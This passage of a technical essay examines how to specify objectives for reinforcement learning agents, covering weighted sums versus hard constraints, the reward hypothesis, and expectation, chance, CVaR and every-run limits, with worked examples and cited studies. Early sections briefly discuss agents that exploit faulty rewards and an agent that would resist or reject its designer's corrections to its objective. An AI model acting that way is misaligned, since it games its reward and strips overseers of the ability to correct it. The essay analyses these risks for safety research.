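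This is most likely to work when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. But sometimes the simplest explanation is wrong. If people reward the robot by pressing a button, it might infer that its goal is to get the button pressed. Armstrong and Levinstein found a similar difficulty with having an AI extend the idea of low impact from one situation to another. A concept such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits every example in which the other AI is off. People can see that the concept is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein knew of no easy way to rule out such concepts in general.

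### An agent that accepts correction

Revision works only if the agent allows it. If the ranking agent maximizes revenue and expects the designer to replace its objective when revenue reaches 5, it has a reason to resist, because preventing the change would let it continue to 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the agent must not hinder people's ability to change its objective. They assume in their model that the agent adopts each new objective and stops when told to.

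*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a safeguard that shows why this assumption matters. The agent treats a surprising new experience as a proposed change to itself. It trains one copy with the experience and one without, then scores both using its current estimates of what is valuable. It learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. On four grid tasks and three simulated robot tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited faulty rewards.

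The method needs initial data that contains no exploitation, which Opryshko and colleagues got for the grid tasks by removing the opportunity to exploit. It also needs the agent's current values to be roughly right. If the agent's estimates are always within ε of true performance, it rejects any experience that would make performance worse by more than 2ε. But an agent that applied the same test to its designer's corrections would reject those that conflicted with its current values, including the corrections it most needed.

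Marklund and colleagues expect that continually updating the objective would reduce how much designers must specify in advance. People could react to what they see the agent do, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The answer depends partly on speed, since people can correct only the harm they notice while the agent can still reverse it.

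## Whether a weighted sum can reach the wanted trade-off

Revising an objective often means changing its weights. This helps only if some choice of weights leads the agent to the outcome the designer wants. For some outcomes, which can be identified geometrically, no such weights exist.

### Sliding a line across the achievable outcomes

On a plot with revenue (A) on the horizontal axis and well-being (D) on the vertical axis, the outcomes the ranking system can achieve with B and C at zero fill a quarter of a disc of radius 10. Outcomes with the same value of A + wD lie on a straight line. The weight w affects only the line's tilt, and raising the value of the sum moves the line outwards without changing that tilt. The agent maximizes the sum by picking the last point the line touches before it leaves the disc.

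The disc's edge curves outwards everywhere, so lines with different tilts touch it at different points. The weight that gives a particular level of well-being is still D/A, so every split between A and D is reachable, except that putting everything into D would require an infinite weight.

With positive weights, the agent's choice is always Pareto-optimal, because an outcome with more of one attribute and no less of the other would have a higher weighted sum. But there may be Pareto-optimal outcomes that the agent won't choose under any weights. If the edge of the set of possible outcomes has a dent, a straight line of equal weighted sum rests on the two sides of the dent and never touches the bottom. Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore select only outcomes on the set's convex outline, the shape a rubber band would take around it.

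Suppose engineers have built just three versions of the ranking system.

| Version | Revenue | Well-being | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-first | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 + 4.5w |
| Well-being-first | 0 | 10 | 10w |

The balanced version is Pareto-optimal, since each of the others is worse on one attribute. It scores higher than the revenue-first version only if w is above 1.22, and higher than the well-being-first version only if w is below 0.82, so no weight selects it, but a hard constraint of D ≥ 4 does. Ramirez and colleagues note that constraints can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome, including those that weighted sums miss.

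If true utility is A + D, missing the balanced version loses nothing, because it is worth 9 and the other two versions are worth 10. More generally, when true utility is a weighted sum, maximizing an objective with the same weights always gives the best outcome. Missing the balanced version matters to a designer who requires a certain level of an attribute, or who cares most about whichever attribute is doing worst.

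### An answer that no weight selects

Ramirez and colleagues give a small problem in which every fixed weight fails. The agent chooses x between 0 and π/2 and tries to make cos x as small as possible, but sin x must not exceed a level ε. As x rises, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted choice is x = arcsin ε, where sin x equals ε. With ε = 0.5 this is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

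If a fixed weight c replaces the limit, the agent minimizes cos x + c sin x. This sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it is concave in between, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the agent goes to π/2 and exceeds the limit by as much as possible. If c is above 1, it goes to 0 and uses none of its allowance. If c is exactly 1, it is indifferent between the two ends.

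Setting c equal to the limit's Lagrange multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), does not help. When ε is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.58, and the slope of the weighted sum is zero at the right answer, π/6. But the sum has its maximum there, so π/6 is the worst available choice for minimizing it.

The points (sin x, cos x) lie on a quarter circle, like the best splits between revenue and well-being, but the agent now wants both numbers to be small. The better outcomes are now on the side facing the origin, and from that side the whole curve is one large dent.

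A violation penalty does recover the answer if its weight is large enough. Suppose the agent minimizes cos x + w × max(0, sin x − 0.5). Up to π/6 the penalty is zero and cos x falls, so π/6 is the best compliant choice, with a score of √3/2, or about 0.87. Beyond π/6 the objective is again an arch, so the only other possible minimum is at the far end, π/2, where the score is 0.5w. The penalty is therefore exact when w is above √3, or about 1.73.

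This threshold is three times the multiplier. In convex problems, any weight above the multiplier is enough to deter every violation, but here a weight between 0.58 and 1.73 deters small violations but not the largest one. With such a weight, an agent that starts at zero and improves by small steps would still stop at π/6, while one that compares all its options would go to π/2.

A learned multiplier can also work. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the constrained answer at every level they tested, as long as they damped the multiplier's updates strongly enough. Damping acts like a squared penalty on violations, so enough of it turns the top of the arch into a local low point.

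Designers will rarely know in advance whether their problem's trade-off curve is non-convex near the level they want. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking requires finding the curve near that level, which means solving the constrained problem first.

### Random mixing and the two-state example

When an agent acts repeatedly and only averages matter, it can fill dents in the set of achievable outcomes by acting at random. A platform could toss a coin each morning and run the revenue-first version on heads and the well-being-first version on tails. Revenue and well-being would both average 5, which beats the balanced version's 4.5. By changing the odds, the platform could reach any average on the line between the two versions. By the same argument, the set of achievable averages is convex in any Markov decision process.

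Randomizing separately in each state can replace the coin toss at the start. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains how to match any policy with one that does this and ignores history. In each state, the new policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the original, with later visits counted for less. The two policies then have the same discounted frequencies of each action in each state, and expected totals depend only on those frequencies.

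In a convex problem, if the weights equal the Lagrange multipliers, the constrained optimum is among the outcomes that score best on the weighted sum. But many other outcomes may tie with it, as Szepesvári shows with a two-state example, so optimizing the sum may not select the constrained optimum.

The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only its first step counts. Each step gives a reward and a safety score. On the left, the agent can stay, which gives 0 for both, or move, which gives a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. On the right, it has no choice and gets 1 for both. The average safety score must not be negative.

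If the agent stays on the left with probability p, its average reward is 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p) and its average safety is 0.25 − 0.75(1 − p). Average safety is non-negative only if p is at least 2/3. Since staying lowers reward, the constrained optimum is p = 2/3. The table compares this policy with that of an agent that maximizes reward plus w times safety.

| Objective | Behaviour on the left | Average reward | Average safety |
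|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 1 | Always moves | 1 | −0.5 |
| Weight of 1 | Indifferent | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| Weight above 1 | Always stays | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hard limit on average safety | Stays two thirds of the time | 0.5 | 0 |

The multiplier is 1. At that weight the agent might stay two thirds of the time, but the objective scores this no higher than any other mix. Geometrically, mixing has replaced the dent with a flat edge, and a sliding line either touches one end of the edge or lies along all of it.

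Szepesvári uses the name "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers are enough to reach the wanted trade-off, and illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only playing all three equally often leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, many policies may score equally well under the right multipliers, and the agent needs one that would still be best if the multipliers could be changed in response to it.

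Some algorithms add the missing step. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) proposes one that searches for the best weights, collects all the policies that tie at those weights, and combines them in proportions that satisfy the limits. In the two-state example, it would mix "always move" and "always stay" in a ratio of one to two. The algorithm solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark planning problems, compared with 808 for earlier methods that also guarantee an optimal policy.

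Learning the multiplier gradually can still fail to reach the wanted trade-off. If the policy adapts fully after each change in the multiplier, it keeps jumping between extremes. Szepesvári found that nearly all published methods that update the policy and the multiplier at different speeds let the policy adapt this way. He recommends changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, although he had not seen a complete proof that this works.

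### Why a penalty on an average is not a reward

Penalizing the agent for negative average safety singles out the right policy, which is to stay two thirds of the time. If the agent maximizes its average reward minus w times the amount by which average safety falls below zero, this policy is the only optimum for any w above 1. However, the designer cannot turn this objective into a reward for each step, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms need.

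Charging w for every move, since each has a safety score of −1, makes each move worth 1 − w, so the agent once again always moves or always stays. If the agent stays two thirds of the time, the charges average 0.25w, even though average safety is zero and no charge is due. The average of the shortfalls is larger than the shortfall of the average because good scores on the right no longer offset bad ones on the left.

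Using a different per-step reward does not help either. An agent's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times how often the agent takes that action in that state. The total is therefore linear in those frequencies, whereas a penalty on expected shortfall has a kink where the limit starts to bind.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study the wider class of problems in which the agent minimizes a convex function of these frequencies. This class includes acting under constraints, imitating an expert, and exploring as evenly as possible. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies, because every reward function has at least one optimal policy that never randomizes, and exploring evenly can require randomizing.

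Their solution is to have one algorithm reset the reward each round according to what the agent has done so far, while a standard learning algorithm finds a policy for that reward. A simple version for the two-state example would add twice the safety score to the reward, but only while average safety so far is below zero. The agent moves in the first round, which puts average safety at −0.5, then stays for two rounds, which brings the average back to zero. This cycle repeats, so over time the agent stays in two rounds out of three.

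Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with suitable algorithms, the average of the policies from K rounds approaches the optimum as K grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The policy from any single round may still be one of the extremes.

### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on a long-running debate in reinforcement learning about Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. If the hypothesis is true, a designer never strictly needs a constraint. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints.

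Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where each gamble gives probabilities to histories of what the agent observes and does. The hypothesis holds if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. *Completeness.* For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
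2. *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. *Independence.* Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. *Continuity.* If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

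The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they guarantee a score for each complete history. The fifth lets the designer split that score into rewards for individual steps, with a discount that can vary between them.

Constrained goals can break independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, gamble X has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected safety score of 0, while Y has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. If expected safety must not be negative, Y is not allowed, so X is better. A third gamble, Z, has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. An equal mixture of X and Z has a reward of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.5, while an equal mixture of Y and Z has a reward of 0.5 and a safety score of 0. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with Y is better because its reward is higher.

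Continuity can fail too. X is exactly on the limit, so mixing in even a tiny chance of Y violates the limit. A gamble with zero reward and zero safety ranks between X and Y, but no mixture of X and Y is exactly as good as that gamble.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that such preferences are irrational. The reversal makes sense if a surplus in one place makes up for a shortfall in another, as with a company's total emissions. It is harder to defend when the shortfall is an injury to a particular person.

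*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses a stricter test, in which a single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the designer does. The paper proves that a goal built from several rewards passes this test only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Maximizing one reward subject to a minimum on another therefore fails the test, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum.

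Their test requires more than making one policy optimal. If the designer only wants one particular nonrandom policy to be optimal, a reward of 1 for each action it would take and 0 for any other is enough, but writing that reward requires already knowing the policy. Skalse and Abate also argue that the reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

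They find similar limits for goals that depend on what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. If the environment is known, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the agent accordingly, but no single reward function works in every environment. The same problem affects impact penalties that reduce an agent's reward when it makes states harder to reach.

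Some goals can be expressed as a per-step reward once the agent has more memory. Suppose an agent randomly receives 0 or 1, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1, and the designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should choose the opposite of what it first received, which it can do only if it remembers the first result. Bowling and colleagues show that this goal violates the fifth axiom, and that adding the first result to the state fixes the violation.

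Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use this device in the survival game Craftax, where killing a harmless creature counts as a violation. Their agent observes its running totals of reward and violations. At each step it receives the change in a utility function of those totals, so these changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. Among agents with similar average scores, theirs exceeded a one-violation budget in 0.4% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for a learned multiplier and 13.8% for a fixed weight. Giving a fixed-weight agent the same extra observations did not reproduce the result.

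Remembering the current episode does not help the agent meet a limit on the average across episodes. In the two-state example, the good scores that offset a move come from other episodes, which the agent cannot see. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding the multipliers to the state and continuing to update them while the agent operates. The agent can then act differently as the multipliers rise and fall, and the method provably samples actions from an optimal policy.

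### What decides whether a weight is enough

A designer who has an exchange rate in mind can use it as the weight. If the designer needs a particular level instead, whether a weight can reach it depends on the shape of the achievable set near that level. Some weight reaches the level if the edge of the set curves outwards there. If the edge is flat, the right weight makes all the points on the flat stretch tie, and if the edge curves inwards, no weight works.

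Flat stretches matter less when the agent makes many different decisions. Suppose the left-hand state in Szepesvári's example becomes 100 equally likely states. Moving still has a safety score of −1, but its reward varies from 0.51 to 1.50 in steps of 0.01. With a weight of 1.175, the agent moves in the 33 states where the reward is higher than 1.175, and average safety is 0.0025, almost exactly on the limit. The constrained optimum differs in only one state, where it moves a third of the time. A fixed weight can therefore do well when the reward gained per unit of safety lost varies a lot between decisions, but it does badly when that ratio is the same everywhere.

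The answer also depends on whether the agent may randomize. Szepesvári notes that companies may find it hard to justify choosing at random what each customer sees. Without randomization, the dents return. In the two-state example, the best nonrandom policy is to stay every time, and any weight above 1 gives that policy. In the ranking system, however, no weight gives the balanced version. Constraints also become harder to use, because even checking whether any nonrandom policy meets them is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

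Designers often learn the shape of the trade-off curve by changing the weight and observing the outcome. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1.1 moves well-being in the original ranking example from 6.7 to 7.4, but it moves average safety in the two-state example from −0.5 to 0.25, the whole available range. When the outcome jumps over the target like this, the designer may have tried weights that were too far apart. If the jump remains however finely the designer divides the interval, the target is on a flat stretch or in a dent, and further tuning will not reach it.

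## What limits on averages, probabilities and worst cases allow

A hard constraint can hold a system at a level that no weight would select. But when the same policy costs little on one run and a great deal on the next, the designer also has to decide what the level applies to. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations, which limit an average, a probability or every single run. A further kind of limit is popular in finance. If C is the total cost of a run, the main choices are:

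- *Expectation limit.* The mean of C is at most d.
- *Chance constraint.* The probability that C exceeds b is at most δ.
- *CVaR limit.* The mean of C over the worst share of runs is at most d. This mean is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For the worst 1% of runs, it is the 99% CVaR.
- *Every-run limit.* C is at most b with probability 1.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds "anytime" versions of these limits, which restrict the cost so far at every moment, not just the final total. A vehicle that runs out of fuel and refuels later could meet a limit on the final total but not the anytime version.

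### Three policies compared

Suppose each of three policies usually costs nothing but occasionally has an accident.

| Policy | Cost of an accident | Probability | Mean cost | Chance of exceeding 10 | Mean of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| Crash | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Ruin | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 |

Neither the mean nor the 99% CVaR distinguishes Scrape from Crash, although an accident under Crash is a hundred times worse. The worst 1% of Crash's runs are mostly runs without an accident, which dilute the accidents in the average. The mean of the worst 0.01% would distinguish the two policies, but it would fail in the same way for some policy with even rarer accidents.

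All three policies satisfy the limit "at most a 1% chance of exceeding 10". Ruin passes because the limit doesn't depend on how far above 10 the cost goes. A limit of 100 on the cost of every run allows only Scrape.

Some limits imply others. A limit on CVaR also limits the mean, because CVaR is never below the mean, and a 99% CVaR of at most 10 guarantees at most a 1% chance of exceeding 10. Wachi and colleagues describe a similar link for unsafe states, where the chance of ever entering one is no higher than the expected number of steps spent in one. A designer can therefore keep the chance of entering an unsafe state at or below 1% by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01, but this limit may be much too strict. If every accident means 50 unsafe steps in a row, it allows accidents in only 0.02% of runs.

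### What the agent does with the room a limit leaves

An optimizer will use whatever its limit does not cover. Suppose the ranking system makes a new choice each day and can use the manipulative format that gives revenue of 16 and well-being of 2. The table shows its best policy under four versions of the floor on well-being. Engagement quality and diversity are zero in every case.

| Limit | Days using the format | Well-being on other days | Average revenue |
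|---|---|---|---|
| Average well-being of at least 7 | 24% | 8.6 | 7.75 |
| Well-being below 7 on at most 1% of days | 1% | 7 | 7.23 |
| Average of at least 7 over the worst 1% of days | 0% | 7 | 7.14 |
| Well-being of at least 7 every day | 0% | 7 | 7.14 |

Under the average limit, the agent does serious harm on about one day in four and offsets this by being needlessly cautious on the other days. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) give this mixture of extremes as a main reason for moving beyond limits on averages.

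The chance constraint allows far fewer bad days, but it doesn't limit how bad they can be. If another format earned 16.1 and pushed well-being down to −1,000, the agent would switch to it and still satisfy the constraint.

Under the CVaR limit, using the format on even 0.1% of days would force the agent to keep well-being at about 7.56 on all the others, which would lose much more revenue than the format brings in. With a looser CVaR limit that required the worst 1% of days to average only 6, the agent would set well-being to 6 every day. Designers could prevent this by also requiring an overall average of 7, and the agent would then use the format on about 0.2% of days.

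### Solving for each limit

Expectation limits are the easiest to handle. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counted for less. The optimizer chooses these frequencies to maximize the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a), where r is the reward, subject to

Σ c(s, a)x(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)x(s, a).

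The second condition requires the visits to each state to equal the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Everything is linear in x, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. The policy then takes each action in proportion to its frequency.

A linear program always has an optimum at a corner of its feasible set. A problem with n states has n visit conditions and one cost limit, so at most n + 1 frequencies are above zero at a corner. If the policy visits every state, it therefore randomizes in at most one of them.

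Forbidding even that much randomness makes the problem hard. Suppose an agent passes through 50 states and can take a different gain in each, at a different cost. Choosing the most valuable set of gains that fits within a budget is the *knapsack problem*, named for packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. An agent that can randomize takes the gains with the best ratio of reward to cost, then takes the next one with just enough probability to use up the budget. If it can't randomize, a quite different combination may be better, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every large case.

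With two limits, it can be hard to find a permitted policy that isn't random. Suppose the agent must charge each of 50 bills to one of two accounts, and each account can cover exactly half the total. Tossing a coin for each bill meets both limits on average, but a nonrandom policy has to split the bills into two groups with equal totals.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability* reports that when limits apply to something other than expected values, finding the best compliant policy is hard even if the agent may randomize. The paper gives the first polynomial-time approximation algorithm for chance constraints. With a fixed number of limits and a finite set of states, the algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best compliant one and exceeds each limit by no more than a chosen tolerance.

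CVaR has a convenient formula:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/(1 − p),

where p is 0.99 for the worst 1%. As Laguel, Malick and Van Ackooij explain in *Chance constrained problems* (2021), the best η is the p-quantile, the level that C stays at or below with probability p. For Crash, η = 0 gives 100 and η = 50 gives 149.5, so zero is better. The limit holds if any η brings the expression down to d, so the optimizer can choose η and the policy together. Once η is fixed, the task is to limit an expected excess.

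Chance constraints are harder partly because a blend of two permitted plans can be forbidden. Suppose one plan fails only in a flood and another only in a fire, and each event has a 1% probability. A half-and-half blend might fail in either event, which would break a 1% limit on the probability of failure. CVaR limits do not have this problem when the underlying costs are convex.

Laguel and colleagues rewrite a chance constraint as two conditions: η must minimize the CVaR formula and must not exceed the permitted level. They prove that a penalty for breaking the first condition is exact at a finite weight. But the weight their proof requires grows with the number of sampled scenarios, and is a thousand times larger for a million samples than for a thousand.

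Limits on the total cost of a run usually also require memory. An agent that has used 3 units of a budget of 25 should often act differently from one in the same place that has used 24. Wachi and colleagues add the remaining budget m to the state and update it by

m → (m − c)/γ,

where c is the cost of the latest step and γ the discount. If costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when each step's cost fits within m. This turns a limit on the whole run into a limit on each step, although the agent still has to avoid situations where every available action would overspend.

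An agent can also use a budget to stay within a limit on expected cost, but the cost so far does not determine the remaining budget, because the expectation includes branches that the agent never enters. In the scheme from *Polynomial-Time Approximability*, an agent with budget b chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state, so that the action's cost plus the average of the assigned budgets, weighted by probability, is at most b. The agent can therefore give a very large budget to a very unlikely state.

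### Spending the budget in unlikely places

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates this with a person who might win the lottery and wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%. Someone who doesn't win will be broke 20% of the time, or 40% after buying a yacht, so the limit rules out the yacht. A winner can save the money, or squander it and be permanently broke. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, squandering the money after a win brings the expected share to only 20.08%, so the best plan under the limit is to squander it.

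A safety limit that worked this way would leave the agent almost unrestricted in rare emergencies. But the example depends on choices being all or nothing. If the person could decide about the yacht by tossing a coin, the spare budget would have another use, and squandering would be worthwhile only if it gave more enjoyment per unit of expected time spent broke than the yacht would.

Budgets can also make a plan look wrong later. Chong and colleagues analyse an example that Haviv published in 1996, in which the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. The agent has a 50% chance of landing in a region where it will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it can choose between a safer option that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The $20 option would raise the overall average to 15%, so the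 agent must take the $10 one. An agent that started at the point of choice could take the $20 option, because 10% is within the limit.

This is a failure of *time consistency*, which requires a plan made at the start to remain optimal for the decisions still to come. Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal if the limit at the point of choice is 5% instead of 12.5%, because the unlucky branch has used up the rest. Whether the plan counts as consistent therefore depends on which later problem it is compared with. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) also makes this general point.

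Haviv favoured every-run limits, which do not let one branch compensate for another. They would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But in Haviv's own example they permit no policy, because the agent cannot avoid the bad region. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences of the agent's own decisions, with a separate limit for each branch.

CVaR limits can be inconsistent too. Suppose the worst half of cases must average at most 10. On quiet days the cost is always 10, and on busy days it is 20 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. Each kind of day meets the limit exactly. But if half of all days are busy, the worst half of cases across all days averages 12.5. A designer who applies the limit before knowing which kind of day it will be would therefore reject a policy that meets the limit on both kinds.

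*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a similar example and a stranger one, in which the designer limits the variance of the cost. One policy has a cost of 10 or 20 with equal probability, so its variance is 25. Another always has a cost of 20, because an agent that avoids a loss in the first stage deliberately incurs a larger one afterwards. Any variance limit below 25 rules out the first policy, even though its expected cost is lower. Chow and Pavone avoid such reversals by building up the risk measure one step at a time and including the remaining permitted risk in the state.

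### Results with trained agents

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared limits on a simulated car that must reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. One agent limited its mean cost. Another limited the mean excess over the budget, so that runs under the budget could not offset runs over it. Both observed their accumulated cost and trained on a range of budgets. A third variant limited the excess but trained only on the budget of 25.

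| Agent | Mean reward | Mean cost | Runs over budget | Mean cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits mean cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limits excess cost | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Limits excess cost, single budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The agent with a limit on mean cost met that limit but exceeded the budget in more than a third of runs. Limiting the mean excess over the budget instead reduced that excess from about 7.6 to 0.6 and lowered reward by only 2%. In theory, requiring a mean excess of zero keeps every run within budget, because the excess is never negative and can average zero only if it is always zero. In practice, Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance and rely on imperfect estimates of cost, so some runs still exceed the budget.

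Their method also accepts a separate limit for each type of cost. On a harder version of the task, with limits of 15 each for hazards, touching vases and moving vases, the agent earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 under a single combined limit. They have not proved optimality guarantees for the full method.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Other members of the family replace the excess term in the CVaR formula with different functions, so designers can choose how heavily to count large losses. The method applies the measure to individual time steps instead of whole runs. For a fixed η, the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with an adjusted reward, and the agent does not need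 to remember its accumulated cost.

A limit on per-step costs does not distinguish costs spread across runs from costs concentrated in a few. Suppose runs last 100 steps. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at a single step in every run, and another incurs it at every step in 1% of runs. If all steps count equally, the two policies have the same distribution of costs per step. Over whole runs, the 99% CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

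Lee and colleagues compared their agents with unconstrained ones on four navigation tasks. Average cost fell from between 38 and 207 to 0.0 on all four. Average reward fell on three tasks, from 24.29 to 2.58, from 60.18 to 39.19 and from 21.89 to 13.56, but rose from 0.93 to 2.42 on the fourth. These averages cover only ten runs, so they show a large reduction in cost but provide little evidence about rare accidents. An agent that failed in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a failure. Training also takes a lot of computation, because each adjustment to η or the multipliers requires a nearly optimal policy for the new settings.

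Chance constraints have proved hard to train on directly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Their theory covers limits on the probability of any violation during a run. When they trained with such a limit, learning tended to stall, possibly because a single yes or no per run was too sparse a signal. They instead limited accumulated cost, and the resulting policies worked on the real robots without further training.

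Mestres and colleagues' practical results go beyond what their theory guarantees. Under their bound, estimating a violation probability to within 0.01, with a 1% chance of error, would require at least 120,000 runs before every update. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the bound and that they lack tight estimates of the errors that standard training techniques introduce.

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can also break a limit because its memory is too short. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that remembers only its last l steps. A policy that meets an expectation limit in this simplified model may still break it in reality. If older information loses influence at a steady rate, the possible error shrinks geometrically as l grows. For example,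 if each step halves this influence and γ is 0.9, so that the total cost cannot exceed 10, the error could be as large as 6.25 with a memory of five steps but at most 0.20 with ten. The designer can compensate by tightening the limit by the possible error, provided some policy can still meet the tighter limit.

### Which limit fits which harm

An expectation limit suits harms that offset one another, such as emissions. A chance constraint suits harms that are all or nothing, such as when a satellite is lost no matter how far it misses its orbit. CVaR suits cases where severity matters and someone can absorb the average of the bad outcomes, such as an insurer setting aside reserves. It is harder to justify if one extreme outcome would bankrupt the insurer.

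An every-run limit is appropriate when no violation is acceptable and the agent can always avoid one. Wachi and colleagues note that such limits usually give more safety and less reward. Testing alone cannot confirm that an every-run limit holds. A thousand trial runs of Crash would have about a 90% chance of including no accident, and the measured mean, CVaR and maximum would then all be zero. The designer needs some other reason to believe the limit holds, such as knowing that the system cannot carry out the forbidden actions.

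All of these limits depend only on the distribution of the measured cost. If a policy causes only harm that the measure omits, its recorded cost is zero in every run, so it satisfies every limit, however strict. In the ranking example, replacing the average limit on well-being with a daily one stops the agent from using the manipulative format, but engagement quality and diversity stay at zero every day.

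## Where the pressure goes when only some omitted attributes are protected

A floor on well-being leaves engagement quality and diversity unprotected. *Displacement* occurs when the agent sacrifices more of those attributes because it can no longer sacrifice well-being. In the ranking example, the amount of displacement depends on how much engagement quality and diversity the agent would have sacrificed without the floor.

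### Two agents under the same floors

An agent that maximizes revenue takes every unprotected attribute to zero with or without a floor, so displacement can do no further damage. Each new floor f adds f to true utility and lowers revenue from A to √(A² − f²). If f ≤ A, the lost revenue is at most f, because (A − f)² ≤ A² − f². A floor the agent can meet therefore never does net harm.

Now suppose the agent needs revenue of only 7 and changes the other attributes as little as possible, measured by straight-line distance. This agent resembles the restrained optimizers discussed earlier. Revenue of 7 uses 49 units of attention, leaving 51 for B, C and D, which used 99 at the start. The closest state that fits is on the straight line from (5, 5, 7) to zero, so the agent multiplies all three by √(51/99), or about 0.718. It ends at (7, 3.59, 3.59, 5.02), and true utility rises from 18 to 19.2.

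If a floor holds D at 7, only 2 units of attention remain for B and C. The closest state has both at 1, so the agent ends at (7, 1, 1, 7), worth 16. This is worse than both the outcome without the floor and the starting state.

| Held at starting level | True utility, agent maximizes revenue | True utility, agent needs revenue of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 19.2 |
| D | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| C and D | 17.1 | 17.1 |
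| B, C and D | 18.0 | 18.0 |

In the last two rows, the second agent cannot reach revenue of 7, so the table assumes it gets as close as it can.

The floor does so much damage because well-being was the least sensitive attribute at the start, so the agent could take attention from it with the least loss. Without the floor, the agent takes about half of the 48 units of attention it needs from D, which lowers well-being by 2 units. The floor forces it to take all 48 from B and C, which lose 4 units each.

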